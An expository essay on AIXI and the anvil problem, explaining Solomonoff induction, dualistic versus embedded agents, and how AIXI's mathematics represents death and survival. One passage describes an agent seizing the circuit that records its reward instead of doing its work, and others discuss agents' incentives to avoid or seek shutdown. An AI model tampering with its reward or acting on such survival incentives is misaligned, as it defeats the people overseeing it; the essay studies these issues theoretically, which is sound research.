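# The anvil problem and what an AI loses by not modelling itself

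## AIXI and the assumption that an agent stands outside its world

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. It specifies which action to take at each step in a world whose rules the agent does not know beforehand. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000. No computer can run it exactly, because it requires unlimited computation, but theorists use it as an upper limit. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind survey that Hutter co-wrote, still treats it as the best-understood formal limit of machine intelligence.

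The anvil problem is an objection to AIXI as an ideal. AIXI treats itself as standing outside the world it acts on. Critics argue that it could therefore drop an anvil on the computer that runs it, since it cannot represent that its thinking depends on that computer. The objection raises the wider question of which abilities an agent loses by leaving itself out of its picture of the world, and whether the loss matters for a system that only proves theorems or plays chess.

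### The loop between agent and environment

Hutter's framework divides everything there is into an agent and an environment. In cycle $k$ the agent takes an action $a_k$, and the environment then returns a percept, which consists of an observation $o_k$ (such as a camera image) and a numerical reward $r_k$. The agent's only aim is to maximize its total reward over a lifetime of $m$ cycles. Rewards can be rare, as in the example in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) of a chess player who receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. Each percept may depend on everything that has happened so far, so the environment can change over time and can contain people.

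Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, models the agent and its environment as two Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. The machines share a tape for actions and a tape for percepts, and each has a private work tape that the other can neither read nor alter. The environment can therefore send the agent unfavourable percepts and low rewards, but it cannot erase what is on the agent's work tape. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, describes the arrangement as a complete separation with two small slits, one for incoming sensory signals and one for outgoing motor signals.

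### Solomonoff's prior

The agent does not know which environment it faces, so it needs a starting probability for each candidate. AIXI takes these from Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s on the simpler problem of predicting the next symbol of a sequence from an unknown source. Solomonoff treated every computer program as a hypothesis about the source and gave a program of $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$. This is the chance that fair coin flips, fed as input to a universal computer (one that can run any program), spell out that particular program. Each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight, and no computable hypothesis starts at zero.

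Suppose a predictor has seen the bits 010101, and only three programs produce a sequence that begins this way, though real machines have infinitely many such programs.

| Program | Length | Weight | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print 01 over and over | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 |
| Print 010101, then 1s for ever | 9 bits | 1/512 | 1 |
| Print 010101, then nothing more | 9 bits | 1/512 | none |

The weights add up to 18/512, and the first program accounts for 16/512 of that, so the predictor gives a probability of 16/18, or about 89 per cent, to the next bit being 0. If the next bit is 0, the other two programs have predicted wrongly and drop out, and this kind of elimination is the only way AIXI learns.

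Short programs raise a string's prior probability, and *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that having more programs that produce the string raises it too. The third program in the table makes the chances of 0 and 1 add up to 17/18 instead of 1, because there may be no further bit. Mathematicians call a probability assignment whose total may fall short of 1 a semimeasure, and Solomonoff's prior is one.

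The prior is attractive because a predictor that uses it learns quickly. Suppose the true source is a computable probability distribution $\mu$. Solomonoff proved that the predictions converge to the true probabilities. Hutter shows that the expected squared errors, summed over the entire infinite sequence, come to at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)$ plus a constant, where $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\mu$. For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, that total is at most about 350 plus the constant. The guarantee requires the true source to be in the hypothesis class, the set of possible worlds to which the predictor gives nonzero probability.

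### The action rule

AIXI turns this predictor into an agent. Its candidate programs take the agent's actions as input and return percepts, and Hutter writes the resulting rule in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[r_k + \cdots + r_m\right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The line is easiest to read from the right. The letter $q$ stands for a program, or one hypothesis about the environment, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. $U$ is the universal machine that runs $q$ on the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. The last sum adds the weights of all programs that would output exactly the percepts $o_1 r_1$ to $o_m r_m$ in response to those actions. Some of those percepts have already occurred, so any program that gets them wrong contributes nothing. The square brackets contain the total reward from the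 present cycle $k$ to the final cycle $m$.

The alternating symbols at the front of the equation represent planning. Each $\sum$ averages over the percepts that the environment might send, and each $\max$ picks the best action at the point where the agent will have to choose. The $\arg\max$ at the far left returns the action with the highest value, which AIXI takes. A chess player reasons in much the same way, choosing a move by considering the likely replies and the best answer to each, but AIXI carries the calculation to the end of its lifetime. It repeats the calculation when the next percept arrives.

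Genewein and colleagues state that no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI, averaged over all computable environments with Solomonoff's weights, though AIXI does not earn the highest possible reward in every environment. Shane Legg and Hutter turned the weighted average into a measure of intelligence, on which AIXI scores highest by definition.

Hutter also defined a computable version of AIXI, called AIXItl. It considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps per cycle, and discards any without a proof (itself of limited length) that the program never overestimates its expected reward. In each cycle it takes the action of the remaining program with the highest estimate. The computation per cycle grows in proportion to $t \cdot 2^l$, so each extra bit of permitted length doubles it.

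### Where the agent is, and where it is missing

The agent does appear in AIXI's rule, in the maximisations over $a_{k+1}, \dots, a_m$. Each maximisation stands for a decision the agent will make later, and the rule assumes that the agent will still be around to make it and will choose well.

The programs $q$ do not include the agent. Each program takes the agent's actions as input and computes only what the agent receives in return. It may describe a room in detail, including a computer on a desk, but it cannot describe that computer as the source of the actions, because they come from outside the program whatever happens to the computer. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's division of mind from matter, because its policy (the rule that leads from a history to an action) is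 fixed and nothing in the environment overwrites it.

AIXI considers only computable environments, and AIXI itself is not computable. Its hypotheses therefore include no world that contains AIXI, as Genewein and colleagues note. Changing the format of the programs would not fix this. The obstacle is separate from the one about ready-made actions, and later versions of AIXI that model themselves have to overcome both.

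### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain the difference between AIXI's situation and ours with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, since nothing in the game can change his brain. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence. She has no controller, and her decisions are part of that world.

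Alexei is a dualistic agent, one whose world model leaves out the process that chooses its actions. AIXI is the precise theory of agents like him. Emmy is an embedded agent, a physical part of the world she reasons about, which can change or destroy her. Demski and Garrabrant list four things that are true of Emmy:

- She has no well-defined input and output channels.
- She is smaller than her environment.
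- She can reason about herself and improve herself.
- She consists of parts similar to those of the environment.

Emmy's small size is the biggest problem for the theory. Solomonoff's method starts with a collection of complete candidate worlds and rules out those that contradict the observations. Emmy cannot store even one complete and accurate candidate, because the world contains her and much else, so guarantees that assume the true world is in the collection no longer apply to her. Being made of parts causes other problems, since the parts can break, she can replace them, and some may end up working against the rest.

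Alexei lacks self-knowledge, but self-knowledge can also cause problems. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. Suppose Emmy knows herself well enough to be certain she will take the five. To find out what the ten would have been worth, she has to compute a probability conditional on taking it. The standard formula divides by the probability of taking it, which is zero, so the result is 0/0. In a version where the agent searches for logical proofs about its own behaviour, it can even prove that taking the ten would yield nothing, then take the five because of that proof, which makes the proof correct. Alexei avoids this problem because his actions are inputs to the game and he can try out any of them in his head.

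### What "modelling oneself" can mean

Hutter defined an agent as self-aware, in a technical sense, if it has and uses a model of itself, including aspects of its own algorithm. He asked whether AIXI meets this definition but did not answer. The question is hard partly because a self-model can represent different things, and an agent may model one of them without the others. For example, a chess program that budgets its time on the clock models its own speed but not the chip it runs on.

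An agent may represent the physical machinery that does its thinking. Soares shows why this matters with a thought experiment called the Heating Up game. An agent faces a box of prizes. It can take one prize, for a reward of 1, or crack the box open and take ten, for a reward of 10. Cracking the box requires reversing a hash, an extremely heavy computation, and the box contains a thermometer. If the agent gives off too much heat, the prizes are destroyed and the reward is 0. The outcome depends on the heat from the agent's own deliberation, which passes through neither its input channel nor its output channel. Hutter's framework cannot represent such a game. The anvil problem also concerns the agent's hardware.

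An agent may represent its own speed, memory and skill at various tasks, but AIXI has no limits of this kind to represent. Hutter gives the example of a message encrypted with RSA, which one can break by finding the prime factors of a very large number. This is easy for AIXI because the rule "find the factors, then decrypt" is short and therefore quick to learn, and the immense time needed to carry it out does not count. That time is what makes the task hard for a real machine.

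Limits on computation can also lead a predictor to give zero probability to its own existence. Soares imagines a predictor that considers only worlds that run for at most $t$ steps per turn. Simulating all of them takes more than $t$ steps per turn, so any world that contains the predictor must also run for more than $t$ steps per turn, and the predictor excludes it. Soares cites AIXItl as an example, but the fit is loose because Hutter's algorithm limits the candidate policies and judges them against the unrestricted prior. The argument does apply to a predictor that limits the worlds it considers.

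AIXI assumes that it will make the best choice at every later step, rather than predicting what it will choose. This assumption is sound for AIXI as long as nothing interferes with the agent, but it can be badly wrong for a limited agent, such as a chess player who sacrifices a knight for an attack and then cannot find the moves to carry it out. *Self-AIXI* is a variant that replaces the assumption with a learned prediction of its own behaviour. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that this resembles human planning, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will ultimately follow.

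Predicting oneself also helps in predicting others. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) compares "decoupled" agents, its term for dualistic ones, with agents that predict their own actions as well as their percepts. When two copies of one AI play a prisoner's dilemma, each gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The decoupled agent treats its copy's move as independent of its own, so it defects. The self-predicting agent treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice, so it cooperates, and the pair get a higher reward.

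### Capability cost

The anvil problem concerns only an agent's hardware, but an agent can also lack a model of its limits or its future choices. The same measure applies to all three. The capability loss from lacking a self-model is the reward or success that an agent loses on a task compared with an agent that has an accurate self-model and the same training, computing power and other skills. This loss depends on the task and the kind of self-model, so an agent can lose a lot by not knowing its own speed but nothing by not knowing its own hardware. The loss may also be zero or even negative, since self-modelling uses computation that the agent could have used for the task.

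The Legg-Hutter measure cannot show what AIXI loses by not modelling itself. It includes only environments that the agent stands outside, so no agent scores higher than AIXI on it, with or without a self-model. The loss appears only on tasks where the agent's own machinery, limits or later decisions affect the result.

In the Heating Up game, an agent whose processor overheats when it reverses a hash loses one prize by not modelling its hardware. It compares 10 with 1, tries for the ten prizes, overheats and gets 0, while an otherwise identical agent that models its hardware takes the single prize. If the processor stays cool, both agents get ten prizes, so the agent without the model loses nothing. If the agent with the hot processor can play repeatedly, it can learn from the rewards alone that trying to crack the box never wins a prize, and its total loss is what it gave up in the rounds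 before it learned.

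## Why such an agent could destroy its own hardware

An agent that loses a prize in the Heating Up game can play again, whereas destroying the computer it runs on would end its ability to act. Critics of AIXI argue that its calculations leave this out.

The criticism began in the comments on "Qualitatively Confused", a blog post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A reader had remarked that with enough computing time one could build a working AI from AIXItl. Yudkowsky disagreed, predicting that both AIXI and AIXItl would "at some point" drop an anvil on themselves "just to see what happens", because neither can conceive that an outside event could change how it computes. The forum LessWrong now hosts the exchange, and its wiki entry on the anvil problem dates his reply to 15 March 2008.

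AIXI explores only when exploring raises its expected total reward, not out of idle curiosity. Yudkowsky used the phrase "just to see what happens" to mean that AIXI would be testing a hypothesis that dropping the anvil brings reward.

### How the calculation goes wrong

A problem of Hutter's shows why an agent with a long life tries options that look worse than the one it has. In every round the agent picks 0 or 1, and each number has a fixed penalty of 1, 2, 3 or 4, all equally likely. It has tried 0 and found that its penalty is 2. The average penalty for 1 is 2.5, so an agent that looks only one round ahead sticks with 0 forever. An agent that plans for all the remaining rounds sees a one-in-four chance that switching to 1 would lower its penalty in every round, and it can go back to 0 if it doesn't. With four or more rounds left, trying 1 lowers the expected total penalty. With 100 rounds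 left, the expected total falls from 200 to about 176. Hutter proved that a planning agent of this kind eventually tries every option, if there are finitely many and its life is long enough.

The reasoning is sound because the agent can always go back. The anvil argument applies the same reasoning to a case where it cannot:

1. Some hypothesis predicts a high reward for dropping the anvil on the computer. Solomonoff's prior gives every computable hypothesis some weight, so there is always one.
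2. Every hypothesis, including those on which the anvil brings no benefit, takes in the agent's later actions as though the agent were still there to choose them.
3. The agent's calculation therefore puts no price on losing the thing that chooses.
4. Unless the agent expects some other cost that outweighs the promised reward, it drops the anvil.

The error is in step 2. The LessWrong entry identifies the same error in AIXI's definition, which assumes that AIXI will take the best action at every step up to the horizon, even after something has predictably destroyed the machine. That assumption would be correct for Alexei, the video-game player, because he could smash a games console inside the game and still have the controller in his hands.

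Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step and has 1,000 steps left. It thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that dropping an anvil on the computer it runs on would double its reward from then on, and a 99 per cent chance that nothing would change.

| | Anvil doubles the reward (1%) | Otherwise (99%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the anvil alone | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Drop it, as the agent calculates | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
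| Drop it, if it in fact destroys the computer in the 99% case | 2,000 | 0 | 20 |

The agent compares 1,010 with 1,000 and drops the anvil. An otherwise equal agent with an accurate self-model compares 20 with 1,000 and leaves it alone, so the capability loss is 980. The agent with the self-model would drop the anvil only if it thought the doubling more likely than not, whereas the dualistic agent in this example would drop it at any probability above zero, because it expects to lose nothing by doing so.

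An agent can make this mistake with something as ordinary as a battery. Suppose a robot earns one point per step for 1,000 steps, its battery lasts 500 steps, and recharging takes ten steps, during which it earns nothing. If the robot's model leaves out the fact that its thinking depends on the battery, it expects 1,000 points without recharging and 990 with it. So it never recharges, and it stops at step 500 with half the points it expected.

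### Why the agent is missing from its own hypotheses

Step 2 would do no harm if AIXI could consider the hypothesis that its actions come from that computer and stop when the computer does. It can't, because the programs it uses as hypotheses receive its actions as input instead of producing them. AIXI is also harder to compute than any of the worlds it considers.

AIXI's hypotheses include every world whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, meaning that its estimates never decrease and approach the true value. This class is slightly larger than the class of worlds whose probabilities a computer can work out exactly. Solomonoff's prior can also be approximated from below. To approximate the prior probability of a string, one can run all programs side by side and add the weight of each one when it prints the string. The total never falls, but nobody can tell when it has stopped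 rising, because a program that has printed nothing so far may still print the string.

Choosing an action is harder because AIXI must compare values, and the order of two rising estimates can change. The estimates for going left and right may be 0.40 and 0.30 now, but 0.41 and 0.45 an hour later. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that for AIXI as Hutter first defined it, with an endless lifetime, no program is guaranteed to settle on the right action, even if it can keep revising its answer. One reason is that two actions may be exactly equal in value, and no amount of computing is sure to reveal the tie. The other is that the original formula counts only futures in which the percepts never end. For a repaired formula, the paper does give a program that eventually settles on an action whose value is within a small margin of the best, but even that agent is not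 computable.

No program can compute AIXI. Suppose one did. Someone could then build a world that runs this program at every step, gives no reward as long as the agent acts as the program predicts, and gives the full reward for ever once the agent does anything else. This world is computable, so AIXI gives it some weight from the start, and the weight never falls below its starting value because the world's predictions keep coming true. Meanwhile AIXI receives no reward, and the reward it expects from its usual behaviour sinks towards zero. Eventually it expects more from deviating, because it still gives weight to the world that rewards this. AIXI must then deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program predicts its choices.

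Wyeth and Hutter write that AIXI has a harder level of incomputability than the environments in its hypothesis class. AIXItl is computable, so it avoids this gap, but it has a similar one because it cannot pick a program that runs AIXItl. Its running time per cycle is of the order of $t \cdot 2^l$, while the programs it chooses among may use only $t$. Bensinger, whose criticism of AIXI comes up below, instead attributes the gap to length, saying that AIXItl is longer than the limit $l$. But Hutter's theorem shows that the length of AIXItl's program grows only with the logarithm of its limits, so it can be quite short.

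Those programs are policies rather than worlds, so Soares's argument about a predictor that excludes its own world better fits another of Hutter's designs, which limits the worlds themselves. If each world is limited to a modest 20 bits and 1,000 steps per cycle, and the agent plans ten cycles ahead with two possible actions and two possible percepts, Hutter's formula gives roughly $10^{15}$ steps per cycle for the agent, far more than any world is allowed. He dismissed this design for a more practical reason, that a chess program built on such brute-force search plays very badly.

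The gap in computability explains less of the anvil problem than it may seem to. People cannot simulate their own brains either, yet they keep them away from anvils. Demski and Garrabrant's point that Emmy is smaller than her world applies to every physical agent, including those that protect themselves well. An agent only needs a rough description, such as "the computer in the corner stops when something heavy lands on it", which is short, computable and available to AIXI. But AIXI cannot represent that its own actions come from that computer, because its hypotheses take those actions as given. The theory of embedded agents by Meulemans and colleagues has to change both the treatment of actions and the gap in computability. In their theory, one program generates the actions along with the percepts, and a special oracle makes the agent's predictions available inside the worlds it considers.

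### Bensinger's three symptoms

Rob Bensinger developed Yudkowsky's remark into a longer criticism in a series of LessWrong posts. In *The Problem with AIXI*, he argues that being Cartesian disqualifies Solomonoff's method as a foundation for AI, and that its uncomputability is a lesser problem. He names three symptoms: immortalism, preference solipsism and a lack of self-improvement.

Immortalism is the anvil problem itself. Bensinger imagines researchers who obtain unlimited computing power, build AIXI and reward it for scientific discoveries. It does so well that they let it design its own experiments, and it decides to drop an anvil on its hardware. It has compared all the images and rewards it might receive afterwards, but not the possibility that it will no longer exist to receive any. Whether AIXI's probabilities can represent an end to its percepts in some other way depends on the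 version of the formula.

Bensinger uses "preference solipsism" to mean that AIXI cares only about its own input. Once AIXI has worked out which circuit records its reward, taking over that circuit is a surer way to a high reward than doing the work. Bensinger grants that this is not a mistake by AIXI's own standard, though it is a problem for the people who wanted the work done. The problem has little to do with self-models, since an embedded agent with the same goal would also want to control the circuit. The difference is that the dualistic agent is more likely to destroy itself in the attempt, because it would tamper with the machine without considering that it might break the part that makes its choices.

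The lack of self-improvement limits ability more directly. AIXI has nothing to improve, because it already has unlimited computation, but every real approximation of it does. Suppose a program has 100 games to play. It wins half its games on a slow processor and would win 80 per cent on a fast one, but it would lose ten games while installing the fast one. It would win 72 games on average with the upgrade and 50 without it. A dualistic agent would decline the upgrade, because its model predicts what follows from each move but leaves out the processor that computes the moves, and so predicts ten lost games and no gain.

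In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger calls the three symptoms "indirect indicators" rather than proof, because an agent can be careless about its own survival, or uninterested in upgrades, without being Cartesian. He concedes that he had not yet done much to show that the obvious patches would not fix them.

### Bridge hypotheses

Bensinger traces the symptoms to how an agent connects its experience to the physical world. AIXI does this with a single rule, fixed in advance, that the agent perceives whatever the environment program prints. A bridge hypothesis is a rule for making this connection that the agent can doubt, test against the evidence and replace.

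His illustration is Cai, an agent that lives in a grid of coloured tiles and is itself made of some of them. Cai might start from the rule that it sees blue whenever the tile to its left is blue, then find that this works only while its own left-hand tile, which holds the sensor, is intact. With a richer rule, Cai could represent which tiles do its reasoning, and that its experience ends if something crushes them. Rules like these let Cai infer the effects of a large injury from a small one. If covering one sensor removes part of its view, destroying all of its sensors will probably leave it with no view.

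Erasing the line between mind and world would not work either, as Bensinger shows with TALE-SPIN, a 1976 program that wrote stories. TALE-SPIN had rules for characters who move one another, and it treated falling as being moved by a character called gravity. In one story an ant slipped into a river. The ant had a friend nearby to rescue it, but gravity had no friends and could not swim, so gravity drowned. Bensinger wants an agent to treat its experiences and the physical world as separate categories and to learn how they connect.

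He calls this project naturalized induction and offered it as an open problem, without a formal theory. Solomonoff's prior needs only a measure of how simple a world is. An agent with bridge hypotheses also needs a measure of how simple a bridge is, and has to weigh a simple world with a complicated bridge against a complicated world with a simple bridge.

### From "could" to "will"

The anvil argument shows that nothing in AIXI's definition ensures that the agent protects its hardware. It does not prove Yudkowsky's stronger claim that AIXI will drop the anvil at some point.

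Nobody seems to have supplied the missing proof. Wyeth and Hutter criticize similarly loose discussions of the most direct way to embed AIXI, which is to let it predict its own actions along with its percepts. They note that people usually assume this variant fails but have not proved it. They do prove that if an opponent picks the actions, the predictor can fail to learn that each percept copies the action before it. This prediction error has no bearing on the anvil problem, and they do not know whether it would occur if the agent chose its own actions.

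The words "at some point" also need justification. Hutter's proof that an agent tries every option concerns problems in which all the options stay open, and it does not carry over to AIXI in general. AIXI drops the anvil only if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss, and in the worked example the loss was zero by assumption. A small change reverses the decision. If the agent assigns a probability of 2 per cent to a hypothesis on which its reward falls to zero after the anvil lands, 1 per cent to the doubling and 97 per cent to no change, the expected reward for dropping the anvil is 20 + 970 = 990. This is less than the 1,000 it expects otherwise, so it leaves the anvil alone, even though it still has no model of itself as a computer.

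The source of the 2 per cent matters a great deal. Without relevant experience, the agent can only weigh hypotheses by program length, and "reward doubles after the anvil" is about as short as "reward stops after the anvil". Which of them weighs more may depend on the choice of universal machine, so the behaviour of an untrained agent is close to arbitrary. That is dangerous in a machine that can lift anvils, but it is not the certainty that Yudkowsky described. Experience can change the weights, and an agent with suitable training might learn the right caution without a self-model. Even with a self-model, some of the danger would remain, because any agent that learns by trial can make a mistake it cannot undo.

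A dualistic agent can also learn much about its own hardware. A close approximation of AIXI might study the computer it runs on, find that this computer sends the commands that move the robot's arm, and notice that those commands tend to lead to reward. It would then have a reason to guard the computer, as a person guards a useful tool.

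## How AIXI's mathematics represents death

If Bensinger is right that none of AIXI's hypotheses contains its death, an obvious repair is to add programs that halt. Critics reply that these programs would always be more complex than rivals that don't halt, and so would get less weight. Suppose AIXI has watched the world through a camera for a year, and one program has predicted every frame. A program that predicts the same frames but halts once an anvil fills the picture needs extra code to describe that condition. If the extra code takes 20 bits, the halting program has about a millionth of the other's weight. Experience cannot close the gap, because both programs have been right about every frame, and AIXI would learn nothing from the only event that could prove the halting program right.

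The critics are right about these two weights, but the anvil argument relies on a hypothesis with the same disadvantage, because a program that predicts a high reward from the anvil also needs an extra clause.

The critics also assume that a program can stop printing percepts only if it contains an instruction to halt. Cole Wyeth replies in the LessWrong post *Responses to All Criticisms of AIXI* that some programs print a finite number of percepts and then run forever without printing another. For example, a program will never print its next percept if it must first find an even prime number greater than 2. Nobody can remove all such programs from AIXI's hypothesis class, because no algorithm can tell in general whether a program will print again. So AIXI gives some probability to its percepts coming to an end, though nothing so far connects that end with anvils.

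### The shortfall as a chance of death

The shortfall of a semimeasure such as Solomonoff's prior is the probability missing from its predictions of the next percept:

$$L_\nu(h a) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid h a)$$

Here $\nu$ is an environment, $h$ is the history so far, $a$ is the action the agent has just taken, and the sum runs over every possible next percept $e$. In the earlier example of three programs, the shortfall was 1/18.

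Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies at that step. In Hutter's framework an agent is only a rule that turns a history ending in a percept into an action, so if no percept arrives, the agent never acts again. The definition can represent any sequence of death risks, because there is always a semimeasure with exactly those shortfalls.

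A more familiar way to model death is as a trap, a state that the agent can never leave and in which it receives the same percept at every step, whatever it does. Martin and colleagues show that the two models are equivalent for an agent that maximises expected reward. They start with any environment that has a shortfall and build a version of it with a death state:

1. They add a new percept, the death percept, with a reward of 0.
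2. They give it exactly the probability that was missing, so that the total is now 1.
3. Once the death percept has appeared, it appears at every later step.

Every policy has the same expected reward in both environments, because futures without the death percept have the same rewards and probabilities in each, and the death percept adds no reward however likely it is. An agent that uses semimeasures therefore behaves as if it received a reward of 0 forever after death, although its definition doesn't specify this. It can avoid death without an explicit concept of it.

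*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which an agent chooses at each step between a safe action with a reward of 1 and a risky action with a reward of 2. The risky action has a one-half chance of killing the agent before the reward arrives. The agent discounts rewards, multiplying the first by 1/2, the second by 1/4, and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or 1. Always taking the risk would be worth 2 if there were no danger. But the agent survives to collect the first reward with probability 1/2 and the second with probability 1/4, so the total is 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + …, or 2/3. The agent therefore plays safe, and would take the risk only if the risky reward were more than 3.

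The shortfall thus makes AIXI's calculation account for the possible loss of all future reward, which the anvil argument assumes AIXI ignores. In the earlier anvil calculation, a 2 per cent chance of the reward falling to zero was enough to stop the agent from dropping the anvil, and a 2 per cent shortfall would have the same effect.

### Why the reward scale matters

A reward of 0 is a bad outcome only if the other rewards are higher. Martin and colleagues study this with an agent that knows its environment exactly, so it has nothing to learn. An action that leads to certain death is worth 0 to this agent because no percept can follow it. They also assume at least one available action has a value other than 0.

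- If rewards are never negative, that other value must be positive, so the agent avoids certain death.
- If rewards are always negative, every action that keeps the agent alive is worth less than 0, so it chooses certain death whenever it can.

Suppose an agent has ten steps left and earns a reward of 0.9 at each. Staying alive is worth 9 and dying is worth 0. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, so that rewards range from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, staying alive is worth −1 and dying is still worth 0, so the agent prefers to die. In most of reinforcement learning, such a shift doesn't affect an agent's choices, because it lowers the value of every option equally. Here the value of death stays at 0, because death is represented by missing probability, which contributes no reward. The designers can prevent the reversal by adding an explicit death state with a reward of −1 at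 every step on the new scale.

Hutter's chess player has a mixed reward scale, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In a hopeless final game, it expects −1 from playing on and 0 if its percepts stop, so it prefers that they stop. If it still has many winnable games to come, it prefers to continue.

Martin and colleagues suggest that designers could use negative rewards as a safety device. An agent with such rewards would end itself once it was capable enough to find a way, instead of improving itself further. They admit that a suicidal agent would be dangerous in its own right, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to end itself would be hard.

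A similar problem arises in active inference, a theory in which agents act to minimise a quantity called expected free energy. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) simulates an agent that moves around a grid and dies when its energy runs out. When the penalty for the dead state was 0, the agent under some settings rated being nearly out of energy above having plenty. Raising the penalty to 1,382, the value consistent with the rest of the model, made the agent live far longer but explore much less of the grid. With a penalty of 100, it both survived and explored.

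### Survival as evidence of safety

AIXI has to learn what its environment is like, and it can learn about death only from histories in which it has survived. Suppose an agent begins with even odds between two worlds that look the same, except that one is safe and the other has a 10 per cent chance of killing it at each step.

| Steps survived | Chance of surviving this long in the dangerous world | Probability that the world is dangerous | Estimated risk of dying at the next step |
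|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 5% |
| 5 | 59% | 37% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 35% | 26% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 12% | 11% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |

After 20 steps the agent assigns the dangerous world a probability of 0.12 / (1 + 0.12), or about 11 per cent. Its reasoning is correct. If 1,000 such agents start, half in each world, then after 20 steps all 500 in the safe world are alive, along with about 61 in the dangerous one, who make up 11 per cent of the survivors. But those 61 agents are now fairly confident that they are safe, even though each still faces a 10 per cent risk at the next step.

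This confidence can lead the agent to a bad choice. Suppose that after step 20 a shelter becomes available that removes all danger, and that moving there takes 15 of the agent's 100 remaining steps. Each step is worth 1, so moving is worth 85. An agent that still gave the two worlds even odds would expect about 54 from staying, so it would move. The agent that has survived 20 steps expects about 90 from staying, so it stays. If it is in the dangerous world, the expected value of staying is only about 9.

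Martin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Any dangerous world has a safe twin, made by rescaling the probabilities of the percepts at each step so that they add up to 1. If a red light and a green light each appear 45 per cent of the time in the dangerous world, and nothing appears otherwise, each light appears half the time in the twin. Either light is more likely in the twin, so each risky step that the agent survives shifts weight towards the twin. The weight would shift back only if the agent died, when it could no longer learn.

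Watching other machines break does not help the agent tell a world from its twin, because the same machines break in the twin, which exempts only the agent. Favouring simpler worlds doesn't help much either, since the instruction to rescale is short whatever the world is like. If that instruction takes 10 bits, the dangerous world starts out 1,024 times as probable as its twin. With a 10 per cent risk of destruction at every step, the two are about equally probable once the agent has survived 66 steps.

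Martin and colleagues also show that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death tends to zero over time for the actions it takes, even if the true world is dangerous. The proof applies the bound on Solomonoff induction's total prediction error to the safe twin, and it assumes that the dangerous world is computable. The result describes the long run, and few agents in a very dangerous world survive that long. With a steady 10 per cent risk of death at each step, only about one in eight agents survive 20 steps.

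### Caution about untried actions

AIXI's estimate of a risk falls in this way only if it takes the risk and survives. Martin and colleagues illustrate this with an agent beside a cliff. It can take a safe action or jump off, which in fact means certain death. If the agent thinks the cliff is equally likely to be fatal or harmless, and jumping offers no great reward, it never jumps. The safe action produces the same percepts whether or not the cliff is fatal, so after 1,000 steps the agent still thinks the odds are even. Martin and colleagues conclude that AIXI learns that it will live for ever, but not necessarily that it would survive every action.

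The same reasoning applies to the anvil. If AIXI starts out cautious enough to leave the anvil alone, it may never see anything that weakens that caution. But an agent that starts out with too little caution may get no chance to correct the mistake.

### The older and newer definitions of value

These results use a newer definition of expected reward than Hutter's. His original definition counts only programs that output every percept up to the final cycle $m$, so if a program stops earlier, even the rewards it has already output are excluded. The newer definition counts every reward, whether or not another percept follows.

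Leike and Hutter use a choice between two actions to show how the two definitions differ. The first action gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. The second gives a tiny reward, say 0.01, and the environment continues forever with no further reward. Under the newer definition, the agent takes the 1. The older definition values the first action at 0 because its history ends, so the agent takes the 0.01.

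The critics describe AIXI as an agent that assumes it will always be there to choose its best action. Wyeth points out that this description fits the older definition better than the newer one. The older definition assumes survival in that it counts only histories that never end. With non-negative rewards, however, it makes the agent avoid death even more strongly than the newer definition does. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, always taking the risky action is worth 0 under the older definition, however large its reward, because the chance of surviving every step is zero.

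Meulemans and colleagues note that the two definitions give the same values in any environment whose probabilities add up to 1. Leike and Hutter adopted the newer definition, their repaired formula, because programs can approximate it. They declined to debate whether an environment can really end.

### Does the shortfall track real danger?

The mathematics can represent death, but the probability it assigns to death may not be sensible. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the shortfall tends to match a real chance of dying. The shortfall depends on which programs stop producing output, and some stop when there is no danger. In the three-program example, the shortfall of 1/18 appeared after six harmless bits.

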